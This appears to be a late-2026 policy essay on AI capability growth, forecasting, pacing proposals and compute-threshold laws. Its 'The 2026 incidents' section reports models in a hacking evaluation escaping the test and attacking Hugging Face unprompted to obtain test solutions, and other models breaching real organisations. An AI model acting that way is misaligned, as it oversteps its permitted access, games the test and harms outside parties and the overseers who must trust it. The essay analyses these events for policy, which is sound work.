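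METR found that progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which fits the model poorly. This doesn't refute the model, since Anthropic's experimental compute may have grown faster. But if AI doubled the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency, efficiency would grow ninefold a year instead of threefold. Even if physical compute then only doubled each year, effective compute would grow 18-fold a year, slightly faster than in the original example, and would take 2.4 years to increase 1,000-fold.

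Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027 because of the poor returns to reinforcement learning and the running costs of inference. His argument doesn't require an overall shortage of compute. This slowdown could coincide with the speed-up that METR reports, and past trends would then be a poor guide to which effect is larger.

### Expert panels and forecasting sites

Surveys of experts give much later dates than the AI Futures Project, partly because their milestone is harder to reach. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. Its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical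 tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

The Metaculus figures below are the community's forecasts in July 2026.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Automation of all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI that passes a few set tests | August 2028 |
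| Metaculus | First general AI, with harder tests and a robotics task | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters | AGI under the institute's definition | Median 2047 |
| Experts | AGI under the institute's definition | Median 2050 |

The institute's dates also assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance and, if it happens, gave 2050 as the middle date. Together these imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. Experts were very uncertain about the date, putting a quarter of the probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065.

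Metaculus forecasters and the institute's experts probably also disagree about the pace of progress, because their different definitions don't explain the whole gap between their dates. The Metaculus definition requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, and the institute's doesn't, yet the Metaculus date is 18 years earlier.

The institute's panel seems to have been too cautious about the near future. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year, with experts predicting 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The 50% horizon has doubled about every seven months over the long run. If the 80% horizon grew at that pace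 from the Mythos result, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of compute have been much more accurate than forecasts of what compute would make possible. Sevilla and colleagues' projections of training runs and data centres were close to the actual figures after two years, while Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI moved by about a decade in the same length of time. Compute also predicts pretraining loss well and average scores on some tests reasonably well. It is much less useful for predicting when a model will acquire a particular skill, how useful the model will be at work, or how fast better algorithms will arrive.

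Experienced forecasters have missed important milestones. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Superforecasters in the tournament gave a 2.3% chance to the gold-medal performance that AI systems achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. One event can't show that forecasters were badly calibrated, but the error is in the same direction as the panel's error about time horizons.

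The *AI 2027* scenario at first erred in the other direction. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that real progress was running at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. Such a grade depends heavily on which measures it includes. An earlier overall grade was 65%, but a critic at Second Thoughts pointed out that it mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, and that uplift was at only 17% of the predicted level. A reply noted that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's prediction.

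By November, Lifland and colleagues put the AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Some of that reversal must reflect real progress, but some comes from different evidence, because the earlier grade used the group's own estimates of uplift and the later one used METR's study of a single company. In August, Lifland still thought 2030 looked like a better forecast for a superhuman coder than the group's older model's date of December 2028. Three months later, he expected a superhuman researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027.

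## Does faster growth make regulation more urgent?

Faster growth gives lawmakers less time between a warning sign and a dangerous capability. Suppose they start writing a law when AI has reached 1/k of a dangerous level on some measure, and the measure doubles at a steady rate. Then

warning time = doubling time × log₂ k

If the dangerous level of computing power is eight times today's level, it is three doublings away. Lawmakers have 21 months if each doubling takes seven months, but only 12 if each takes four. A law that takes 18 months to pass and come into force would be in time in the first case and six months late in the second.

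Both rates are realistic. METR has found that the length of software task AI models can complete has doubled about every seven months over the long run, with a doubling time of just over four months since 2023. The rate also differs between fields. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) puts the doubling time at seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity. With a five-month doubling time, the warning lasts 15 months, so the same law would come three months too late for a danger that grows with AI's hacking skill.

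### When the growth rate matters

If a law takes 18 months to put in place, lawmakers must start while the dangerous level is still about 6 times AI's current capability if capability doubles every seven months, or about 23 times if it doubles every four. If the dangerous level is much more than 23 times current capability, they can wait for a while at either rate. If it is less than 6 times, a new law will be late at either rate. Which growth rate is right affects the decision only when the dangerous level is between 6 and 23 times current capability.

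Someone can accept every measurement of exponential growth and still see no need for a law this year if they think dangerous AI would take a thousand times more computing power than today's systems use. People who think dangerous AI already exists can argue for regulation without citing the growth rate.

The range also depends on how long lawmaking takes, which has varied from a few months to more than five years. President Biden's 2023 executive order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports on the largest training runs. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The table counts the EU's AI Act from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.

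| Rule | Months from start to effect | Head start needed, 7-month doubling | Head start needed, 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, reporting | 3 | 1.3× | 1.7× |
| California's SB 53 | 12 | 3.3× | 8× |
| New York's RAISE Act | 22 | 9× | 45× |
| EU AI Act, fines for general-purpose models | 63 | 510× | 55,000× |

The quick rules were also weaker or easier to undo. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, and President Trump revoked Biden's order after 15 months. The EU took longer partly because its original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Even counting from ChatGPT's release, the EU needed 44 months before it could fine anyone.

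The calculation's main assumption is that the measure tracks harm. METR's time horizons cover software tasks, but the damage from an attack also depends on who has the model and how well the targets defend themselves. Nobody knows the dangerous level either. If it is half what lawmakers think, they have one fewer doubling of warning, a loss of a third in the first example. Measurement error can be larger. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned 3.7 doublings, more than the three doublings between one eighth of the dangerous level and the level itself.

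The formula also assumes that lawmakers learn about the best models immediately. In November 2026 Anthropic had an unreleased model that had finished training in July. At a four-month doubling time, a delay like that lasts one full doubling. A modest acceleration matters less, since a 12-month warning would shrink only to about 11 months if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

### The case for acting early

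In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to act. He thinks this is likely if scaling laws continue for another year or two. He says these laws predict an exponential increase in general cognitive ability, but that overstates them, since they predict a model's error on text and not its abilities. His point about slow lawmaking, however, depends only on the measured trend in what models can do.

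In 2023 and 2024, Amodei writes, nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so binding rules could easily have created pointless duties and missed the main dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. By June 2026, he thought Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models posed real risks to cybersecurity, that biological risks might soon follow, and that governments were at least a year behind. He now wants compulsory tests and audits for frontier models, like those for aircraft, with the power to block or reverse a release.

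Aviation regulators have established tests, which AI regulators mostly lack. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal covered how federal law would override state law in far more detail than the measurement methods and assessors that the rest of the plan needed. Most of those methods and assessors did not yet exist. This is a reason to start developing them early, but it also means that a law requiring good test results today would have little to enforce.

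In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for pacing, or deliberately slowing the improvement of the most capable models so that safeguards can keep up. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

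At a four-month doubling time, that forecast implies that the swarm is only about three to eight times short of the necessary capability. A law that takes 18 months would come too late. If Amodei is right, his forecast is a better argument for steps that companies can take immediately than for new legislation. Anthropic has committed to one such step, giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. His other two steps, coordination among companies in democratic countries and then between governments worldwide, would take longer.

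Slowing down helps only if people use the time well. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models can act as agents and sometimes deceive or cheat, so researchers can study these problems directly. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. AI agents have also made safety researchers faster, so each month gained should allow more safety research than it would have in 2023. But slowing AI progress would also slow improvements in those agents.

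In July 2026, employees of the leading companies had made a more limited request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for doing so together don't exist. More than 1,200 people signed at first, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026), and the total later reached 1,386.

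The letter is good evidence that many senior researchers worry about the pace, but weaker evidence that employees in general do. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed. Some employees may have agreed without signing.

The signatories also disagree. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thinks a plan is better than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would prefer that companies design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Outside the companies, Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording far too mild. He said that if experts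 disagreed this much about the safety of a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. Meta's chief scientist signed, but The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Mark Zuckerberg complained the same day that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

### The case for restraint

Exponential growth can also be an argument against trying to control AI. In *Compounding Intelligence*, a study for the free-market Mercatus Center, Qureshi (2024) expects computing power and AI capability to keep growing. He argues that if chips and open models keep improving, an ordinary university laboratory will eventually be able to train human-level AI. In his view, a country that slowed its own companies would only be less prepared when its rivals had such AI.

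The possibility that cheap training would eventually make control impossible is a serious objection to a permanent slowdown, but a weak one to testing or reporting rules. It can even support acting sooner, because governments could use controls only until then and may want that time to prepare.

Early rules may also have the wrong target. Qureshi thought compulsory tests would be a mistake in 2024, because researchers were still learning how to measure AI and more capable models appeared every few months. Faster growth strengthens this objection as well as the case for urgency. During the 18 months it takes to make a law, capability rises sixfold at a seven-month doubling time and 23-fold at a four-month one, so lawmakers write rules for much weaker models than those the rules will govern. The EU's 2021 proposal had this problem, and people now dispute whether the EU set its later threshold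 of 10^25 FLOP at the right level. A duty to report incidents should stay useful longer than a rule that names a particular test.

Qureshi's main cautionary example is nuclear power. He says the US regulator approved no new reactors from the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 until 2012, and American innovation in nuclear energy stalled. Regulation was only part of the reason. Utilities had been cancelling reactors before the accident because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. Still, a country does lose benefits through excessive caution, and those losses attract much less attention than an accident does.

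Amodei illustrates the harm of delay with his father's death from a disease that became curable just a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If so, slowing AI by a year could lead to a great many deaths. The delay would do less harm if slow adoption, rather than the ability of the newest models, is holding back the benefits.

Another worry is that regulation protects the companies that help write it. Qureshi thinks early restrictions could leave AI in the hands of a few large companies and harm open-source developers. In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had become Trump's AI adviser that year, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture its regulators. A rule can be good whatever a company's motives for supporting it, and lawmakers can exempt small developers. The worry is more persuasive when leading companies propose agreeing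 to limit the pace of progress. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support.

Sacks had also argued in August 2025 that fears of a rapid takeoff were wrong, because the leading models were at similar levels and none had improved itself so fast that it left the others behind. The best models were still fairly close together in late 2026. But METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, largely with AI's help, which weakens his point about self-improvement.

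*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to imitate and less advanced methods to steal. This weakens the common objection that restraint would help China, but the American lead would probably still shrink. If American companies worked at half speed for a year and Chinese companies at full speed, the lead would shrink by six months of progress. If the Chinese companies slowed to three quarters of their old speed, it would shrink by three months.

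Export controls on chips could offset some of that loss, and some people on both sides of the regulation debate support them. The Trump administration's policy has been mixed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped by then.

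### Making society more resilient

Instead of restricting developers, Qureshi would prepare society for misuse, starting with the energy grid, health care, water and food supplies. Better defences can buy time by raising the level of capability that an attacker needs. Suppose they double that level every 12 months, and AI starts at one eighth of it. The gap then closes at the difference between the two rates:

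months per doubling of the gap = 1 ÷ (1/d − 1/12)

where d is AI's doubling time in months. If d is seven, the warning lengthens from 21 months to about 50. If d is four, it lengthens only from 12 months to 18. The same effort buys much less time when AI improves quickly. Defences in hospitals and power companies also do little to prevent an AI company from losing control of a model.

Qureshi does consider it "eminently reasonable" to require companies to disclose when they train very large models, and to make large data centres check who their customers are. That is close to Anthropic's position in 2024, when it wanted transparency but not compulsory safety standards. Much of the disagreement since then is about whether the evidence now justifies going further.

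### Acting too early or too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that society can change a technology fairly easily while it is new, but can't yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended choices that society can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong, because he didn't expect better forecasting to solve the problem.

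The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a related "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may come too late to prevent harm. The experts discuss reducing this problem by agreeing in advance on measures that new evidence of risk would trigger, or by requiring developers to show that a model is safe before they release it.

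Faster growth in capability makes the evidence dilemma worse. If capability doubles every seven months, a study that takes a year describes models about a third as capable as the newest ones. If it doubles every four months, they are an eighth as capable. Growth has less effect on Collingridge's dilemma, because people come to depend on a technology by adopting it, and AI has been adopted more slowly than the models have improved. But a few decisions are irreversible from the start, such as publishing a model's parameters, because nobody can recall every copy.

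Collingridge's advice favours early rules that are easy to drop. A reporting duty that expires after three years is a small commitment, since Congress can let it lapse. A new licensing agency is much harder to remove, because its staff and the companies it has licensed will have reasons to defend it. But companies have less reason to invest in following a rule that is easy to drop.

### Preparing now and binding later

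Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, find empirical evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. They are less sure how much this automation would accelerate AI capabilities or create severe risks, so they would prepare now to slow the riskiest research but not slow it yet. The government would set thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or into spreading the benefits of existing AI.

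Their 23 recommendations cover transparency, government expertise, risk management, ways to verify international agreements, resilience, competition with China and diplomacy. Each is meant to be worthwhile, or at least impose little burden, even if automated research never becomes dangerous. They are also meant to avoid slowing the use of existing AI, putting cautious companies at a disadvantage, or creating a regulator that others could misuse. For example, companies would be legally required to disclose how they manage risks, but sharing more about the science behind AI progress would be voluntary.

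Preparation shortens the time between a warning and a response. Suppose Congress passes a law that lets a regulator act within three months of a company crossing a threshold. With a four-month doubling time, the threshold could be as high as 60% of the dangerous level. If lawmakers instead had to start from nothing, and passing a law took 18 months, they would have to begin at about 4% of that level. The prepared law gives them about 15 more months to gather evidence before they restrict anything. They would want a margin for error, but even a threshold four times lower would be 15% of the dangerous level, still above 4%.

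The hardest part is setting the threshold and knowing when a company has crossed it. Fist and colleagues point out that much of the best information is inside the companies. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, couldn't measure the acceleration there precisely. A company that knows the threshold also has a reason to keep its measured results just below it.

An official must also be willing to use the power. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The botnet that Amodei fears within 6 to 12 months might not count as imminent. A secretary who opposes regulation might never issue an order, and another might issue one to punish a company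 for political reasons.

Fist and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, but they warn that without preparation, a public backlash could produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. Something like this may already be happening. Crowell & Moring report that voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres in November 2026. Many of those voters were probably thinking about electricity bills rather than dangerous AI, and restricting local data centres does little to make the models safer.

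Preparing now and adopting binding rules later seems the best approach to risks that are still uncertain, because it wastes little if the danger is far away and saves a lot of time if it is close. It is less suitable for a risk that has already materialised.

### The 2026 incidents

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave regulators direct evidence about present models. The Decoder describes OpenAI's account, in which the company was running an internal test of hacking skill, called ExploitGym, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with reduced refusals. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw, gained extra privileges and reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test and attacked it without being told to.

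Companies other than OpenAI also had this problem. That month, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Amodei considers the incidents at these other companies less severe, but thinks every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

Models have already broken out of tests and attacked outsiders, so governments have good reason to require secure testing, prompt reporting and independent investigations, even if AI never improves again. These incidents also show a gap in proposals modelled on aviation, because a rule that only blocks unsafe releases would not have prevented an attack by a model still being tested. The FRONTIER Act would cover more of this gap by requiring developers to report on catastrophic risks from internal use and to disclose critical safety incidents within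 72 hours.

The incidents are weaker evidence for pacing. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, the economic damage was minimal, and the test involved reduced refusals. To get from there to hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, Amodei has to assume that capability will keep growing rapidly and that companies won't fix the faults in time. The number of incidents also doesn't show how quickly the danger is growing, because companies may be looking harder for such behaviour or disclosing more of it.

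The incidents have still changed some minds. Before the attack, Mowshowitz supported preparing for a slowdown but opposed forcing one. Afterwards he thought OpenAI in particular might need to stop and fix severe problems with its models' behaviour. In a 2024 study, Qureshi wrote that the actual harm from AI had been minuscule and that policy should follow empirical evidence. His assessment of the harm is now out of date, and by his standard the incidents justify stronger safeguards at AI companies, although they don't resolve his concerns about concentrated power or competition with China.

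### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. By 1 December they had at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

The Democrats' majorities will still be too small to pass AI laws without Republican help. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats will have. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, about 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives would have to join them. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI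 rules. But Amodei describes the administration's June 2026 executive order as an incremental step towards a greater role for government.

The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties and would require independent audits and incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is revising it to add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models, and to override only less strict state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to the changes. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further, with a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Amodei set out his principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

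National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expects hearings and document requests first, and says many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election. It considers bipartisan measures more likely to pass, such as chip export controls, which Congress may add to the annual defence bill. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the threat of a veto creates an opportunity for light rules that address the main concerns. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could create enough support to overcome the president's opposition.

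Without a compromise or a crisis, a binding federal law may have to wait until Trump leaves office in January 2029, two years after the new Congress convenes. Over those two years, a capability that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold, and one that doubles every four months grows 64-fold. States may act sooner. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and California and New York have already passed laws on frontier models.

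## Laws triggered by training compute

The frontier AI laws of California and New York and the EU's AI Act all impose duties based on how much compute was used to train a model, regardless of what the model can do. Training compute is a rough guide to a model's abilities and an even rougher one to its danger, but most defenders of compute thresholds want to use them only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

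### A first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that regulators should use compute as an initial filter. A developer whose model passes the threshold would have to notify the government and test the model for dangerous capabilities, and the results would help determine which safeguards the model needs. They think compute alone generally shouldn't determine the safeguards, because it is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They also think most requirements in a full set of AI laws shouldn't depend on training compute.

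The case for training-compute thresholds rests largely on how poorly the alternatives work before a model is trained. Capability tests are a better guide to danger, but a regulator can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. The number of users also matters, but nobody knows it before release. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a cloud company can check the figure without learning how the model works. Training costs rise with compute, so small developers mostly escape the rules. A developer can stay under the threshold by using less compute, but Heim and Koessler point out that this generally makes the model less capable and therefore less risky.

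That last argument is weaker than it was in 2024, because developers can now make capable models with less of the compute that these laws count. Epoch AI warns that this count may become a poor guide even to which models are the most advanced.

A compute threshold can cover harmless models or miss dangerous ones. Covering harmless models does little damage if the first requirement is cheap to meet. Suppose a threshold covers 100 models, of which five are dangerous. If each model's developer only has to file a notice that costs $20,000 to prepare, the 95 unnecessary notices cost $1.9 million in total. If each model has to go through a $5 million licensing process, the unnecessary cost is $475 million. Lowering the cost doesn't address dangerous models below the threshold, so the law also needs another way to reach them.

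The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges what thresholds are for, and that better algorithms will probably weaken the link between compute and risk gradually. But even gradual change can outpace a legislature. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a threshold tied to a particular capability will be ten times too high after about two years.

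*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also treats a threshold as a filter and adds that courts could use training compute even where no law sets a threshold. For example, a judge deciding whether a developer should have foreseen some harm could consider how much compute was used to train the model.

### What the laws require

| Rule | Training compute | Other test | Status in December 2026 |
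|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP | None, but providers can contest the presumption | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26 (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | Over 10^26 | Compute costing over $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the fuller duties | In force since January 2026 |
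| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the fuller duties | Takes effect January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm), but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, US bills more often combine a higher compute threshold with a test of cost or revenue.

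A provider whose model exceeds the EU's threshold must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. The Commission's guidelines use a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, which means its provider must meet the Act's basic duties on documentation and copyright.

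President Biden's order required less. Developers training models with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about their training plans, describe how they protected the model's parameters, and share the results of safety tests. They also had to report any safeguards they adopted because of the tests, but the order didn't require any particular ones.

California's SB 53 follows recommendations in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote after the governor vetoed SB 1047. A California Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and says it takes "a very light-touch approach". Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to National Law Review, they must also send the state assessments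 of the risks from their own use of the models, by default every three months.

Smaller companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations have fewer duties, but they must still publish a transparency report. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review. Legislators added the revenue test late in the bill's history. According to an earlier California Assembly analysis, the threshold was then $100 million and was meant to spare smaller start-ups.

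New York's law is very similar after amendments in early 2026, although developers get 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. In both states, the basic duties mostly require developers to provide information, which is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend for a compute threshold. The EU goes further by requiring providers to reduce the risks they find.

### What counts towards the total

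A threshold treats developers equally only if they all count the same operations. In 2024 Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pretraining compute, because scaling laws describe its effect, fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to it, and developers fine-tune the same model so often that a regulator would have to keep remeasuring.

The EU uses a broader count. According to a recital (an explanatory passage) in the AI Act, the total includes compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning, generating synthetic data and other activities meant to improve a model before release. SB 53 counts compute used for the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

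The case for counting more than pretraining compute looks stronger now than it did in 2024. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre by outside experts including Heim, estimates that one stage of fine-tuning added about 1% to the pretraining compute of the largest Llama 3 model. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, post-training took about 20% of the total. The study recommends counting by default all computation that directly contributes to the final model's parameters, but notes that this advice would probably have been different a year earlier.

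For doubtful cases, the study proposes counting computation if it either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. The second criterion can greatly change the total. When AlphaGo Zero played against itself, generating one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and learning from it took about 10^11, so counting only the learning would leave out more than 99% of the computation.

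Erben and colleagues compared two ways of estimating a model's total training compute, from chips and from model size, on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They would require developers to report both estimates and would use the geometric mean (the square root of their product) as the total. For Llama 3 70B, whose two estimates lie on either side of the EU's threshold, the geometric mean is about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold.

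Letting companies choose a method, as the Commission does, is simpler but gives a developer near the threshold a reason to choose whichever method produces the lower figure. But an error of 40% is small when thresholds are a factor of ten apart. Under the study's proposal, developers also would not have to track minor items in detail if these together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks.

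Compute thresholds are harder to apply to modified models. A company that fine-tunes a large open-weight model could inherit the original developer's entire compute total and become subject to rules designed for a far richer company. Under the Commission's guidelines, it counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original model's training compute. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. At $2 per H100-hour and 30% of peak speed, that would cost about $56 million, so few start-ups would have reached it by accident.

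Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the compute threshold or after learning that it will. Erben and colleagues think a developer would normally know this one to three weeks before the final pretraining run begins, because developers plan such expensive runs in advance. The Commission can learn little about a model's dangers from an early notice, since the model doesn't exist yet. Erben and colleagues would therefore ask for more detail after training and again when the model is final.

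Regulators also need a way to check the compute totals that companies report. Warning signs would include a large gap between a company's two estimates and a model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. With legal protection, employees could alert regulators to false figures. Finding an undeclared training run is much harder. Cloud companies hold useful records, but it is unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators demand them.

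### How growth strains a fixed number

A fixed threshold goes out of date in two ways when compute and efficiency both grow. Suppose the largest training run grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. After three years, the largest run is 125 times bigger, and a capability that used to take 10^25 FLOP takes about 4 × 10^23. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP then covers many models that are far behind the frontier. It also misses new models that use less compute but can do everything a 10^25 FLOP model could do when lawmakers set the threshold.

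To keep its original distance from the largest run, the threshold would have to rise. To keep covering the same capability, it would have to fall:

| Years later | Threshold that follows the largest run | Threshold that follows the capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 15 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 225 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 3,375 |

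The ratio between the two columns grows 15-fold a year, the growth rate of effective compute. Slower growth in physical compute would not help much. If the physical compute used in the largest run grew only 2.5-fold a year, the columns would still differ by a factor of about 420 after three years.

Lawmakers therefore have to decide what the threshold is for, which Erben and colleagues say is still an open question under the AI Act. It should rise with the largest training runs if the aim is to learn early about new capabilities, but fall as methods improve if the aim is to cover every model with a certain dangerous skill. A falling threshold, however, would soon cover people whom no regulator could realistically supervise. A run of 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP costs about $700,000 on the assumptions above, and would cost about $200,000 after three more years of progress in chips.

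A fixed threshold also gets cheaper to cross. A run of 10^25 FLOP now costs about $19 million. If chips keep improving at 49% a year, the same run will cost less than $6 million in three years. Heim and Koessler expected this and gave it as a reason to raise thresholds over time, because otherwise the rules would apply to companies less able to bear the burden.

Better defences against misuse can also justify a higher threshold, but a regulator cannot assess those defences from training compute and would need separate evidence before raising the threshold for this reason.

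### Fixed, rising and relative thresholds

The number of models above a fixed threshold grows quickly. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will have passed 10^26 (90% intervals). They also expect more models to be added each year than the year before. A relative threshold that includes only models within a factor of ten of the largest run so far would cover a much steadier number, with median forecasts of 14 to 16 new models a year.

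These numbers matter because regulators have limited staff. Suppose a thorough evaluation takes ten people three months. Fifteen models a year would need about 38 evaluators, which a government could plausibly hire. Two hundred models would take 500 person-years. The EU mostly leaves evaluation to the providers, which reduces its workload, but it still has to read the results and judge whether the providers reported them honestly.

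In 2025 Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP for this reason. They thought 10^25 covered too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. In their view, a threshold worked best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also suggested reviewing the threshold twice a year. The AI Act allows the Commission to update it, but it still appeared to be 10^25 in December 2026.

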